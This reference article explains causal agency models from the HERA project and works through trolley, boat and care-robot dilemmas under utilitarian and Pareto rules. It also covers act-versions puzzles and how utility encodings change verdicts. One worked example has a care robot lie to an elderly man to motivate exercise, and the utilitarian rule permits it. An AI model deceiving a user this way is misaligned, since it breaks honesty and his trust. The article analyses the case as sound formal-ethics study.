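# Outcome-based rules of permissible action in causal models of agency

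## What a causal model of agency contains and how it works out an outcome

Under an outcome-based rule of permissible action, whether someone may do something depends on what would happen if they did it. Ethical theories with such rules are consequentialist. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) contrasts them with deontological theories, which are based on an action's intrinsic value or the agent's intentions and means, and with hybrids of the two. One hybrid is the principle of double effect, which allows harm as an unintended side effect of a sufficient good, but never as an aim or a means.

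An action is permissible under a rule if the rule allows it, and forbidden if the rule does not. If a rule demands the highest total of good and two actions tie for it, both are permissible, so a permissible action need not be better than every alternative. By this reference's own convention, an action is required if it is permissible and every alternative is forbidden. *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, comes close to this when it states the utilitarian principle as a claim that an agent ought to do the action with the highest utility. That wording doesn't fit ties, because more than one action then has the highest utility.

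A machine can apply an outcome-based rule only if someone first writes down what the agent could do and what each action would cause. The causal agency model is a format for this description. It comes from *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, a 2017 paper by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel about a software library for robots that have to make moral decisions.

### The six parts

A boolean causal agency model M is a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W). "Boolean" means that every variable is either true (1) or false (0). The basic format has no probabilities or degrees of injury.

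- **A** is the set of action variables, a1, a2 and so on. An action variable is true if the agent performs that action.
- **C** is the set of consequence variables, such as "the man dies".
- **F** is the set of structural equations, one for each consequence. An equation such as c3 := a1 ∧ ¬c1 means that c3 occurs exactly when the agent performs a1 and c1 does not occur.
- **I** is a list of sets of intentions, one set for each action.
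- **u** gives each action and each consequence a utility, a whole number that is positive for good things and negative for bad ones.
- **W** is the set of options. Each option w makes exactly one action variable true and the others false.

Lindner and colleagues place three constraints on the intention sets. A set consists of literals (variables or their negations) and may not contain both a variable and its negation, so an agent cannot intend both that a man dies and that he does not. The set for an action must contain the action itself, which makes every action in the model voluntary. The action must also causally influence every consequence in its set, so an agent cannot intend, by pressing a button, something that the button does not affect.

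The standard example is the runaway trolley. A trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In the version of Lindner and colleagues, a1 is throwing the switch and a2 is refraining, while c1 stands for the death of the one and c2 for the death of the five. The rest of the model is short:

- c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1
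- u(c1) = −1 and u(c2) = −5
- u(¬c1) = +1 and u(¬c2) = +5
- I(a1) = {a1, ¬c2}

The utilities count lives, with a positive value for each survival and a negative value for each death. The definition assigns utilities only to variables, not to their negations, so u has to be extended to literals for the example to work. The intention set includes the rescue of the five and omits the death of the one, which the bystander foresees but does not aim at. The modeller specifies this set directly instead of deriving it from the equations.

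### From an action to an outcome

Evaluating the equations with an option's action values gives that option's outcome. In the trolley case this takes one step, because both consequences depend only on a1.

| Option | a1 | a2 | c1 (the one dies) | c2 (the five die) | What holds, with its utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | c1: −1; ¬c2: +5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ¬c1: +1; c2: −5 |

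Deciding which actions in the table are permissible requires a rule for judging the rows, and rules differ. The utilitarian principle, for example, permits only throwing the switch.

Equations can also refer to other consequences, and then there may be no definite outcome to apply a rule to. Take two consequences with the equations c1 := c2 and c2 := c1 (this reference's own example). Both equations hold whether the consequences are both true or both false, so the agent's action does not settle what happens. If the equations are instead c1 := ¬c2 and c2 := c1, no assignment of values satisfies both.

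The remedy is to ban cycles. A consequence v_i depends on another variable v_j if, for some fixed setting of all the rest, switching v_j changes the value that the equation for v_i returns:

f_i(…, v_j = 0, …) ≠ f_i(…, v_j = 1, …)

Lindner and colleagues require that no variable depend on itself, either directly or through other variables. Formally, the transitive closure of the dependence relation must be a partial order. Action variables depend on nothing inside the model, because the option sets their values from outside.

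If a causal model has no cycles, its consequences fall into levels. Level-one consequences depend only on the action variables, so the option determines their values. Consequences on each higher level depend on the action variables and on lower-level consequences, whose values are already known. Each option therefore determines one outcome.

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give an example with two levels. An agent wants to read a book and can press a light switch. Their version of the format adds a set B of background variables, which, like actions, get their values from outside the equations. Here the background variable is whether the bulb is broken. The equations are lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken and canReadBook := lightOn. If the agent presses the switch and the bulb is intact, lightOn is true on level one,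 which makes canReadBook true on level two. If the bulb is broken, both are false whatever the agent does.

### Intervention and but-for causes

The utilitarian principle needs only the outcomes, but other rules also depend on which parts of an outcome the agent's action caused. To determine this, the format uses interventions, which come from the theory of causation. An intervention sets the values of one or more variables, overriding their equations and leaving the remaining equations in force. An intervention written as a set of literals X turns the model M into a new model M_X, in which every literal in X is true.

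The 2017 paper by Lindner and colleagues has a slip in its definition, which makes a variable outside X true in M_X if and only if it was true in M. Read literally, this freezes everything downstream of the change. In the option where the bystander throws the switch, setting a1 to false would leave the man on the sidetrack dead, so throwing the switch would not count as a cause of his death. By the same reasoning, no action could cause any consequence. Lindner and Bentzen give the clause that the idea requires, under which a variable outside X takes the value given by its own structural equation. Action variables have no equation, so they need a separate rule. Bentzen's lecture slides *Formal Ethics for Social Robots* (2017) add that actions and background conditions outside X keep the values they had.

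With this in hand, the definition of a but-for cause has two conditions. A literal y is a but-for cause of φ in option w, written y ⇝ φ, if and only if

1. y and φ both hold in M under w, and
2. φ fails in M_{¬y} under w.

In words: both things happened, and without y, φ would not have.

If the bystander throws the switch, a1 and c1 are both true. Intervening to set a1 to false makes c1 false, because c1 := a1, and the man lives. Throwing the switch is therefore a but-for cause of his death. The same intervention makes c2 true, because c2 := ¬a1, and the five die, so throwing the switch is also a but-for cause of their survival.

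The man's death is not a cause of the five's survival. If we set c1 to false and leave a1 true, the equation c2 := ¬a1 still returns false because it does not include c1, so the five still live. In the vocabulary of double effect, his death is a side effect and not a means. If his body were what stopped the trolley, the equation for c2 would have to include c1, and his death would be a cause of their survival. The but-for test is known to fail when two causes compete to produce the same effect, but that does not happen in the trolley case.

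### Why refraining has its own variable

With only two options, a2 looks redundant, because the bystander refrains exactly when a1 is false, and ¬a1 could express that. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models the trolley problem with a single action variable A, which is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if he does not.

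Lindner and colleagues give two reasons for the extra variable for refraining. The practical reason is that, with three or more actions, ¬a1 no longer means refraining, since it also holds when the agent does some third thing. The moral reason is that they want refraining never to cause harm directly, though it may let harm happen, so they keep the refraining variable out of the equations. Lindner and Möllney adopt this as a general convention in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, a later paper on the same software. The refraining variable never appears in a structural equation, so refraining never causes anything.

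When the bystander refrains, a2 and c2 are both true. The but-for test sets a2 to false, but a1 stays false because an intervention on one action variable leaves the others unchanged. The equation c2 := ¬a1 still makes c2 true, so the five die anyway and refraining is not a but-for cause of their deaths.

In the state this intervention produces, the bystander neither throws the switch nor refrains from throwing it. This state is not an option in W, since every option contains exactly one action. Setting a1 to false when he does throw the switch leads to the same state. So in this model the causal test compares each action with a situation in which nobody does anything. Refraining counts as harmless because it doesn't change that situation. Lindner and Möllney explain the idea in terms of effort, counting harm as caused when the agent could have avoided it by doing less.

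The following calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how much depends on the encoding. The definition of a but-for cause applies to any literal, including ¬a1. When the bystander refrains, ¬a1 and c2 both hold, and setting a1 to true makes c2 false. So the bystander's not throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the five deaths, while his refraining is not, although the two coincide in every option of the model. Halpern's single variable gives the same result as ¬a1, since setting A to 1 prevents the five deaths and A = 0 is therefore a cause of them. The distinction between doing and allowing thus depends on the modeller's choice of variables and the decision to test a2 rather than ¬a1. Someone who thinks that a bystander who lets five people die has caused their deaths will reject those choices, and the mathematics cannot settle the dispute.

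The choice also limits what a refraining agent can intend. An intended consequence must depend on the action, and nothing depends on a2, so the intention set for refraining can contain only a2 itself. The format therefore cannot represent a bystander who stands still in order to spare the man on the sidetrack. This does not affect the utilitarian principle, because the table lists −5 for refraining whether or not refraining caused that outcome.

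### Origins, and rules as formulas

The causal half of the format comes from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, whose structural models already had equations, interventions and the ban on cycles. Their models distinguish exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine. In Halpern's model of the trolley problem, an exogenous variable determines which action the agent takes. The causal agency model leaves out the exogenous variables, so the option determines the action directly.

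The other half comes from the philosopher John Horty's work on the logic of agency, known as STIT (for "seeing to it that"), which describes the choices open to one or more agents at a moment. Bentzen (2016) combined the two halves in a conference abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*. He put the actions of several agents at the root of a causal graph and modelled intentions as sets of consequences, which allowed him to go beyond Horty's purely consequentialist principles. The 2017 version has no explicit agents, which Lindner and colleagues list among its limitations.

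Bentzen (2016), in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots*, took his test case from an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues. Their robot saved other robots, which stood in for humans, from walking into a dangerous area. It did this by moving in front of them, which caused a small discomfort. When two of them were at exactly the same distance, the robot could dither between them and save neither. Bentzen proposed reducing the question of whether double effect permits an action to whether a certain formula is true.

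HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a project that Lindner and Bentzen started in 2016, turned this into software, which is now available in Python and Prolog. Its core is a model checker, a program that computes whether a formula holds in a given model. Besides the usual logical connectives, the language in Lindner and Möllney can express that one literal causes another, that a literal is good, bad or neutral, and that the agent intends it. (The printed definition of "bad" has its inequality reversed; bad things are those with negative utility.) An action is permissible under a rule if and only if the situation that results from the action satisfies the rule's formula.

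Lindner and Möllney's shortest rule, ¬Bad(a), is deontological: an action is permissible if it is not bad in itself. They apply it to a trolley case with one person on each track, where pulling the lever and refraining both have utility 0, and the checker returns "permissible" for both. Many textbooks claim that deontology forbids pulling the lever. Lindner and Möllney reply that a modeller who regards pulling the lever as the same thing as killing the person can give that action a negative utility, which makes it impermissible under the same rule.

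## Two rules for comparing options: the highest total and Pareto dominance

In a causal agency model, each option has exactly one outcome. Two of the rules that Lindner and colleagues define for these models depend only on the outcomes, not on what the agent caused or intended. The utilitarian principle compares outcomes by their totals, and the Pareto principle compares them item by item.

### The utilitarian principle

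For an option w, let cons(w) be the set of consequences and negated consequences that hold if the agent chooses w. The utility of the set is the sum of the utilities of its members, which is an assumption about value and not a theorem. An option w is permissible under the utilitarian principle if and only if

u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(w′)) for every available option w′.

In the trolley model, throwing the switch totals −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining totals 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle permits only throwing it.

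In the second model of Lindner and colleagues, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. The crew can throw that person overboard (a1), in which case he or she dies and the other three passengers live, or refrain (a2). The possible consequences are that the boat sinks (c1), that the biggest person dies (c2) and that the other three die (c3).

- c1 := ¬a1, c2 := a1 ∨ c1 and c3 := c1
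- u(c2) = −1 and u(¬c2) = +1
- u(c3) = −3 and u(¬c3) = +3
- I(a1) = {a1, ¬c3}

The equation for c2 covers two ways the biggest person can drown, alone or with everyone else. The sinking itself has no utility. If the crew throws the person overboard, c1 is false, c2 is true and c3 is false, for a total of −1 + 3 = 2. If the crew refrains, all three consequences are true and the total is −1 − 3 = −4, so the principle permits only throwing.

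In the third model, a care robot looks after the elderly Mr. Smith, who doesn't want to exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. Action a1 is lying and a2 is refraining from lying. Lying leads to a chain of consequences: Mr. Smith has a false belief (c1), is motivated (c2), exercises (c3) and is healthy (c4).

- c1 := a1, c2 := c1, c3 := c2 and c4 := c3
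- u(c1) = −1, u(c4) = +5 and u(¬c4) = −5
- I(a1) = {a1, c4}

Lying makes the whole chain true and yields −1 + 5 = 4. Refraining makes the whole chain false, but Lindner and colleagues give no value for ¬c1, the absence of a false belief. Refraining yields −5 if ¬c1 is worth nothing, and −4 if it is worth +1, on the pattern of the other models. Either way, the principle permits only lying.

The utilitarian principle permits every option with the highest total. When the number of options is finite, at least one option must have the highest total, so the principle always permits something.

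With infinitely many options, there may be no highest total. In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, Douglas Portmore (2016) imagines that God will give him and his loved ones as many days in heaven as the number he thinks of. There is always a larger number, so every option has a better alternative. Portmore accepts that nothing he could do in this situation is permissible. This problem cannot arise in a causal agency model with a finite list of actions.

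### Pareto dominance

Under the utilitarian principle, a large good can outweigh a small harm. The Pareto principle involves no such trade-offs and forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

Call a literal that holds in an option a good consequence if its utility is positive and a bad one if its utility is negative. Option w0 dominates option w1 if and only if

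1. every good consequence of w1 also holds in w0,
2. w0 has a good consequence that does not hold in w1, or w1 has a bad consequence that does not hold in w0, and
3. every bad consequence of w0 also holds in w1.

An option is permissible under the Pareto principle if and only if no other option dominates it.

In the trolley model, the Pareto principle permits both throwing the switch and refraining, because neither option dominates the other. Refraining has one good consequence, the survival of the man on the sidetrack. He dies if the bystander throws the switch, so condition 1 fails and throwing does not dominate refraining. Refraining does not dominate throwing either, because the five die when they would have lived had the bystander thrown the switch.

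In the boat model, throwing the biggest person overboard dominates refraining, so the Pareto principle forbids refraining. Refraining has no good consequences, so condition 1 holds trivially. Throwing saves the three others, which satisfies condition 2. Its only bad consequence is the death of the biggest person, who also dies if the crew refrains, so condition 3 holds too.

In the lying model, refraining loses Mr. Smith's health and lying adds a false belief. Neither option dominates the other, and both are permissible.

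| Model | Option | Total utility | Utilitarian principle | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Throw the switch | 4 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Trolley | Refrain | −4 | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Boat | Throw the person overboard | 2 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Boat | Refrain | −4 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lying | Lie | 4 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Lying | Refrain | −5 (or −4) | Forbidden | Permissible |

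The Pareto principle permits everything that the utilitarian principle permits, both in these models and in general. Suppose that w0 dominates w1. Then w0 has all of w1's good consequences, no bad consequence that w1 lacks, and at least one more good consequence or one fewer bad one. Its total must be higher, so no option dominates an option with the highest total. It follows that the Pareto principle, too, always permits something when there are finitely many options.

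The converse fails because dominance depends only on the signs of the utilities, not their size. If the trolley threatened five million people instead of five, the Pareto principle would still permit the bystander to refrain, which is one way it can permit killing on a large scale.

Changing a single equation can change whether one option dominates another. Suppose the biggest person on the boat is a strong swimmer who would survive the sinking (this reference's own variation). The equation for c2 is then c2 := a1. Refraining has a good consequence that throwing lacks, so throwing no longer dominates it and the Pareto principle permits both. The utilitarian verdict does not change, because the total is 2 for throwing and −2 for refraining.

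The Pareto verdict on lying also depends on where the modeller puts the badness of the lie. Lindner and colleagues mention that someone with a deontological view could assign the −1 to the action a1 instead of to the false belief. But their definitions of both rules count only consequences and their negations, so read literally, they would leave out the −1. By this reference's own calculation, lying would then total 5 and have no bad consequence, so it would dominate refraining, and the Pareto principle would forbid the robot to be honest. To avoid this result, the definition has to count the action's own utility as well.

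### Are dilemmas harder when the rules disagree?

In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) tested whether people find a dilemma harder when the two rules disagree about it. They reasoned that a dominant option leaves nothing to weigh. In the boat case, the people harmed by action are a subset of those harmed by inaction. In the trolley case, the two groups do not overlap, so saving one group means sacrificing someone who was safe.

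The experiment used the trolley case, the boat case and a pregnancy dilemma, in which a woman is about to give birth to triplets. If the doctors treat her, the triplets live and she dies. If they don't, she lives and the triplets die. The equations have the same form as in the trolley model, with three deaths in place of five, so the two rules again give different results. Kuhnert and colleagues also modelled a case that the experiment did not include, in which the military can shoot down a hijacked airplane before it crashes into a populated area. The passengers die either way, so the case has the same structure as the boat case.

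Sixty paid participants, 33 of them women, were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw the three possible pairs of dilemmas and chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming that they should aim to save lives. They then rated how much harder it was on a slider from 0 to 100.

| Pair | Choices of the harder dilemma | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 and 30 | Not significant |
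| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 | p ≤ .05 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 and 16 | p ≤ .001 |

The choices went in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. An exact two-sided binomial test on 38 against 22 gives p ≈ 0.052 (this reference's own calculation), which narrowly misses the threshold that Kuhnert and colleagues report. Only the comparison between the trolley and the boat is clearly significant. The slider ratings showed no significant difference within any pair, but they are a weak test because participants rated only the dilemma they had just chosen, so each comparison was between different people.

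A larger problem is that the boat was the only dilemma in the experiment on which the rules agree, so anything else peculiar to that story could explain why people found it easier. The even split between pregnancy and trolley fits the hypothesis that they are equally hard, but sixty people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Kuhnert and colleagues ask for a replication with balanced materials and a larger sample. Lindner and colleagues go well beyond this evidence when they cite the study as showing that the two rules disagree in exactly the cases that people rate as difficult. The study tested only three dilemmas and did not include the lying dilemma, on which the rules also disagree.

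Other experiments provide some indirect support. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies in which people felt less confident and had more difficulty when utilitarian and deontological considerations pointed to different decisions. A demanding second task did not change this. However, these studies did not examine conflicts between totals and dominance.

The printed definition of dominance in Kuhnert and colleagues also has a slip that would undo their classification. It counts consequences with a utility of zero as bad, whereas Lindner and colleagues require a negative utility. If the boat's staying afloat has utility 0, it counts as a bad consequence of throwing the person overboard that refraining does not have. Condition 3 then fails, and the boat case is classified the same way as the trolley case. Their own worked example lists only the biggest person's death as bad,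 so they evidently meant to require a negative utility.

### How verdicts depend on the list of options

Both rules compare an option with its alternatives, so adding or removing an alternative can change the verdict. Suppose that the bystander in the trolley case has a further action a3, pulling an emergency brake that stops the trolley before it reaches anyone (this reference's own example). The equation for the deaths of the five becomes c2 := ¬a1 ∧ ¬a3, and c1 := a1 is unchanged.

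Throwing the switch has the same outcome as before, with a total of 4, but pulling the brake saves all six people, for a total of 6. The utilitarian principle, which previously required the bystander to throw the switch, now forbids it. The Pareto principle permitted both original options and now forbids both, because pulling the brake dominates each.

Adding an option without changing the outcomes of the existing ones can make a permissible option forbidden, but never a forbidden option permissible, because whatever was better than the forbidden option is still available. Leaving out an option can therefore make a model too permissive. For example, if the modeller forgets the brake, the software will permit the bystander to kill a man unnecessarily.

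Norcross (1997) accepts this dependence. He argues that a consequentialist can judge an action only as better or worse than possible alternatives, and that recognising this makes consequentialism stronger. According to *From contextualism to contrastivism in moral theory* (2025), he holds that we need context to determine which alternatives we are comparing an act with. In a causal agency model, the modeller supplies that context by writing the list W.

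### Compound acts as options

A list can also go wrong by containing too much. People often do several things at once, and it isn't obvious whether each of them, or only the combination, should count as an option. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued in *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968) that utilitarianism contradicts itself on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out his argument, which rests on two principles:

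- **Distribution:** if someone ought to do both A and B, then they ought to do A and they ought to do B.
- **(U):** someone ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to them.

Suppose that doing A and B together is best. (U) then implies that the agent ought to do both, and distribution implies that the agent ought to do A and ought to do B. But (U) requires an act that ought to be done to have better results than every alternative, so A must have better results than B and B must have better results than A, which is impossible.

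In Fred Westphal's example, a teacher named Tom can open a window for ventilation and shut a door to keep out noise, and it is best to do both. Castañeda's argument then seems to imply that opening the window is both better and worse than shutting the door.

Castañeda blamed the "only if" in (U) and proposed removing it. That stops the derivation, but it leaves open whether utilitarianism can give any necessary condition for an act to be obligatory. Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if the agent cannot do both. Tom can open the window and shut the door, so neither act needs better consequences than the other to be obligatory.

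The causal agency model always meets Bergström's requirement, because each option makes exactly one action variable true. Tom's choice needs four variables: opening the window and shutting the door, only opening the window, only shutting the door, and doing neither. If fresh air and quiet are each worth 1 and their absence is worth 0 (this reference's own numbers), the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The utilitarian principle then permits only doing both. No contradiction follows from forbidding "only opening the window", because this now means opening the window and leaving the door open.

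Dag Prawitz and Westphal tried a different repair, attaching a time to each act. Tom's opening the window would then be compared only with other things he could do at that moment, and shutting the door only with other things he could do a moment later. Harold Zellner found a counterexample. Tom can commute to campus and teach his classes, which is best; lend his car to two people who want to go on a date, which is second best; or commute to campus and skip his classes, which is worst. If he commuted, he would in fact skip his classes. Commuting is therefore not the best thing he can do at the time, although it is the first part of the best thing he can do overall.

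Zellner's case also causes trouble for a model that meets Bergström's requirement. Suppose "commute and teach" has value 3, "lend the car" has value 2 and "commute and skip" has value 1 (again this reference's own numbers). If these are the options, the utilitarian principle requires Tom to commute and teach. But the modeller could instead treat teaching as a consequence, with an equation that makes it false because Tom would skip. The options are then "commute", with value 1, and "lend the car", with value 2, and the principle requires Tom to lend the car. Lending the car is therefore forbidden on the first list and required on the second, although each list contains only incompatible options and covers everything he can do.

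Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, calls this the problem of act versions. An act can have more specific versions whose outcomes differ from its own. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent's future misconduct should count as a fact about the world. Actualists hold that what Tom ought to do depends on what he would do next, while possibilists hold that it depends on what he could do next. As Gustafsson points out, the choice of list makes no difference to a possibilist, who gives each act the value of its best version. Commuting would then be worth 3 on either list.

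Portmore illustrates the problem with a doctor whose patient needs an injection. A proper dose would be best, no injection would be worse, and an improper dose would kill the patient. If the doctor injected him, she would use the improper dose, because she despises his race and is forming the intention to kill him. If "inject" is an option in its own right, its outcome is the patient's death, so the doctor ought not to inject. Yet she can easily give the proper dose, which requires injecting him.

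Portmore's solution, maximalism, applies the rule only to the most specific options. A less specific act is permissible if some permissible specific option includes it, so injecting is permissible because injecting the proper dose is. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* that a maximal set of acts covers everything the agent can do up to the last act of their life. No causal agency model contains options that long, so a modeller can follow maximalism only in part, by splitting an action whenever the agent controls how to carry it out and the difference matters to the outcome.

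Maximalism is the usual response, but Gustafsson rejects it. He had already argued in *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* (2014) that it gives the wrong prescriptions in some cases. In 2024 he proposed comparing each act only with not doing it, an idea he traces to Jeremy Bentham. His main argument is that an act ought to be done exactly when not doing it is wrong. A list of incompatible options cannot contain both an act and its omission unless they are the only two entries, so for a longer list the maximalist needs a second, derivative account of why omissions are right or wrong.

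The proposal also has strange results. Jacob Ross describes a grandfather who is about to accidentally give his granddaughter a glass of arsenic. He could instead give her water, or bleach, which would severely injure her but not kill her. If he did not give her bleach, he would give her the arsenic. Giving her bleach is therefore better than not doing so, and under Gustafsson's rule he ought to give it to her.

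Gustafsson replies that, under the rule, the agent also ought to give her water, and that this is the only way for the agent to avoid doing anything wrong. If he gave her water, it would no longer be true that she would otherwise get arsenic, so he would no longer be obliged to give her bleach. Gustafsson adds that the trouble comes from actualism, since maximalists who are actualists get similar results when the choices come one after another.

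We can apply Gustafsson's rule to a causal model of agency with three or more options only if the model also specifies, for each act, what the agent would do instead.

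## How the utility of a compound outcome is computed

The utilitarian principle ranks options by the sum of the utilities in each outcome. Lindner and colleagues obtain this sum from a general convention, under which a conjunction of literals is worth the total of its members:

u(l1 ∧ l2 ∧ … ∧ lk) = u(l1) + u(l2) + … + u(lk)

Utility is not defined for other compound formulas, including disjunctions such as "the one dies or the five die". The utilitarian principle does not need these utilities, because an option determines the value of every variable and its outcome is therefore always a conjunction.

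### What the absence of a harm is worth

The formal definition of u does not cover negations, so a modeller has to decide what utility to assign to the absence of a consequence. The trolley case has three obvious encodings. Lindner and colleagues use the third, and the comparison of the three is original to this reference.

| What has a utility | Throw the switch | Refrain | Options with a total above zero |
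|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | −1 | −5 | Neither |
| Survivals only | 5 | 1 | Both |
| Deaths and survivals | 4 | −4 | Throwing only |

Throwing the switch has the higher total in every row, and this is no accident. Let x_i(w) be 1 if consequence i occurs in option w and 0 if it does not. Let p_i be its utility when it occurs and n_i the utility of its absence. The total for option w is then

Σ [p_i x_i(w) + n_i (1 − x_i(w))] = Σ n_i + Σ (p_i − n_i) x_i(w).

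The sum of the n_i is the same for every option, so only the differences p_i − n_i affect the ranking. If the modeller assigns values to survivals instead of deaths, each difference stays the same and every total rises by a constant, which is 6 in the trolley case. If the modeller assigns values to both, each difference doubles, so the new total is twice the old one plus the constant: 2(−1) + 6 = 4 and 2(−5) + 6 = −4. Doubling the totals and adding a constant doesn't change which is higher.

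The proof holds only if the modeller treats every variable alike. In the lying model, health and ill health both have utilities but the absence of a false belief does not, which doubles the weight of health relative to honesty. Lying still has the higher total utility with the original numbers. But suppose the false belief had a utility of −7 instead of −1 (this reference's own variation). If health has a utility of 5 and ill health 0, lying totals −2 and refraining 0, so the robot must be honest. If ill health has a utility of −5, refraining totals −5 and the robot must lie.

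The Pareto principle does not have this problem, because "health is good" and "ill health is bad" impose the same condition on dominance. Writing down both has the same effect as writing down either one.

Other rules require a total above zero, so the encoding can change their result. One is the proportionality condition in the principle of double effect. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes the version in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, as requiring an action's overall utility to be positive. As the table shows, throwing the switch passes with a score of 4 if survivals count alongside deaths, but fails with −1 if only deaths count, even though the same people live and die in both versions.

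A ranking doesn't fix a zero point. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove 2013, first presented in 1995) notes that utility theory is unaffected by affine transformations, which multiply all utilities by a positive number and add a constant. Adding a constant can change the result of a threshold test, so the modeller has to say what zero stands for.

One remedy is to subtract the total of a baseline option. With refraining as the baseline, throwing the switch scores 4, 4 and 8 in the three encodings, so it passes in all of them. The modeller then has to justify the choice of baseline. If the bystander can also use the emergency brake, which would save all six people, throwing the switch still passes against refraining but fails against braking, because braking has the better outcome.

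### Counting one harm several times

Addition also requires that each good or bad thing appear in the list only once. This reference's own example starts from the version of the trolley case in which only deaths have utilities, and describes the death on the sidetrack in more detail. The trolley strikes the man, he bleeds, his heart stops, he stops breathing, his brain stops working and he dies. Each of these six events is a variable. The first has the equation c1 := a1, and each of the others takes the value of the one before it.

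If each variable has a utility of −1, throwing the switch totals −6 and refraining still totals −5. The utilitarian principle now requires the bystander to let the five die, although the only change is that more variables describe the one death.

To prevent this, the modeller should give a utility only to what is good or bad in itself. Lindner and colleagues mostly do so. In their boat model the sinking has no utility, and in the lying model Mr. Smith's motivation and exercise have none, because they matter only for their effect on his health. G. E. Moore drew this distinction in the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that a means has no intrinsic value, so we would lose nothing of value if we could have the same result without it.

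The software cannot do this check for the modeller, because it depends on what the variables mean. An equation that copies the man's death has the same form whether the new variable is "his heart stops" or "his daughter loses her father", but only the daughter's loss is a further harm that should have its own utility.

Some redescriptions are harmless, such as splitting the single variable for the deaths of the five, at −5, into five variables at −1 each, which changes no total. Even the harmful redescriptions, which add a copy of a variable, don't affect the Pareto principle, because the copy holds in exactly the same options as the original and so cannot create or remove dominance.

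### Parts that interact

Even if every item appears only once, one item's contribution may depend on the others. Suppose a patient would benefit from either of two drugs, each worth 3, but taking both would kill him, for an overall value of −10 (this reference's own example). Let c1 mean that he takes the first drug and c2 that he takes the second. Adding the utilities of c1 and c2 gives 6, so the utilitarian principle would require the lethal combination.

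The modeller can repair the total with a third variable, c3 := c1 ∧ c2, at −16.

| Option | Plain sum | Sum with c3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | 0 |
| First drug only | 3 | 3 |
| Second drug only | 3 | 3 |
| Both drugs | 6 | −10 |

The same repair works for any utility function on boolean outcomes. Let U(S) be the intended utility of the outcome in which exactly the consequences in the set S occur. Start with a constant equal to U(∅), the utility of the outcome in which none of them occurs. Then go through the non-empty sets in order of size and give each S a term

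t(S) = U(S) − (the constant and the terms of all smaller sets contained in S).

The term for a set S of consequences counts only if everything in S occurs. By construction, the terms that count for any outcome, plus the constant, add up to that outcome's intended utility. For the two drugs, the formula gives t = −10 − 3 − 3 − 0 = −16.

A set of n consequences has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, so the sum may need that many terms. Ten consequences can require 1,023 terms, and twenty can require 1,048,575. No method can reduce this number in every case, because the 2^n possible outcomes can have unrelated utilities. The utility of a compound outcome can always be computed by addition, but this saves work only if most of the interaction terms are zero.

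Even when the totals are correct, other rules can still give wrong verdicts. In the repaired drug model, c1 and c2 still count as good consequences, and only the lethal combination of both drugs produces both. No other option can dominate that combination, so the Pareto principle permits giving it to the patient. The principle also forbids giving him neither drug, because giving just one dominates giving neither.

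A better model would assign utilities to what happens to the patient rather than to what he takes. In this model, "relief" has utility 3 and is true if he takes exactly one drug, while "death" has utility −10 and is true if he takes both. The totals are the same as before, but taking one drug now dominates taking both, so the Pareto principle forbids the combination. What the principle forbids can therefore depend on how the modeller divides the same total among the variables.

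### When a plain sum is enough

Bacchus and Grove state that a person's utility function can be written as a sum, with one function for each part of an outcome, if and only if the parts are *additively independent*. They take this condition from multiple-objective decision theory, relying on earlier work by Peter Fishburn and by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The parts are additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that give each part the same probabilities, even if the lotteries differ in which parts tend to occur together.

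In one example, an agent's outcomes combine health and wealth. The agent assigns a utility of 5 to being both healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. One lottery gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, for an expected utility of 2. A second gives a 1/2 chance of both and a 1/2 chance of neither, for an expected utility of 5/2. Both lotteries offer a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, but the agent prefers the second, so health and wealth are not additively independent.

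The condition is demanding when applied to deaths. Suppose one option carries a half chance that two people both die, and otherwise neither dies, while under another exactly one of them is certain to die, with a coin deciding which (this reference's own example). Someone who adds up deaths must be indifferent between the two options, since each person has a half chance of dying in both. Someone who prefers the second option because it rules out losing both people cannot represent that preference with a plain sum.

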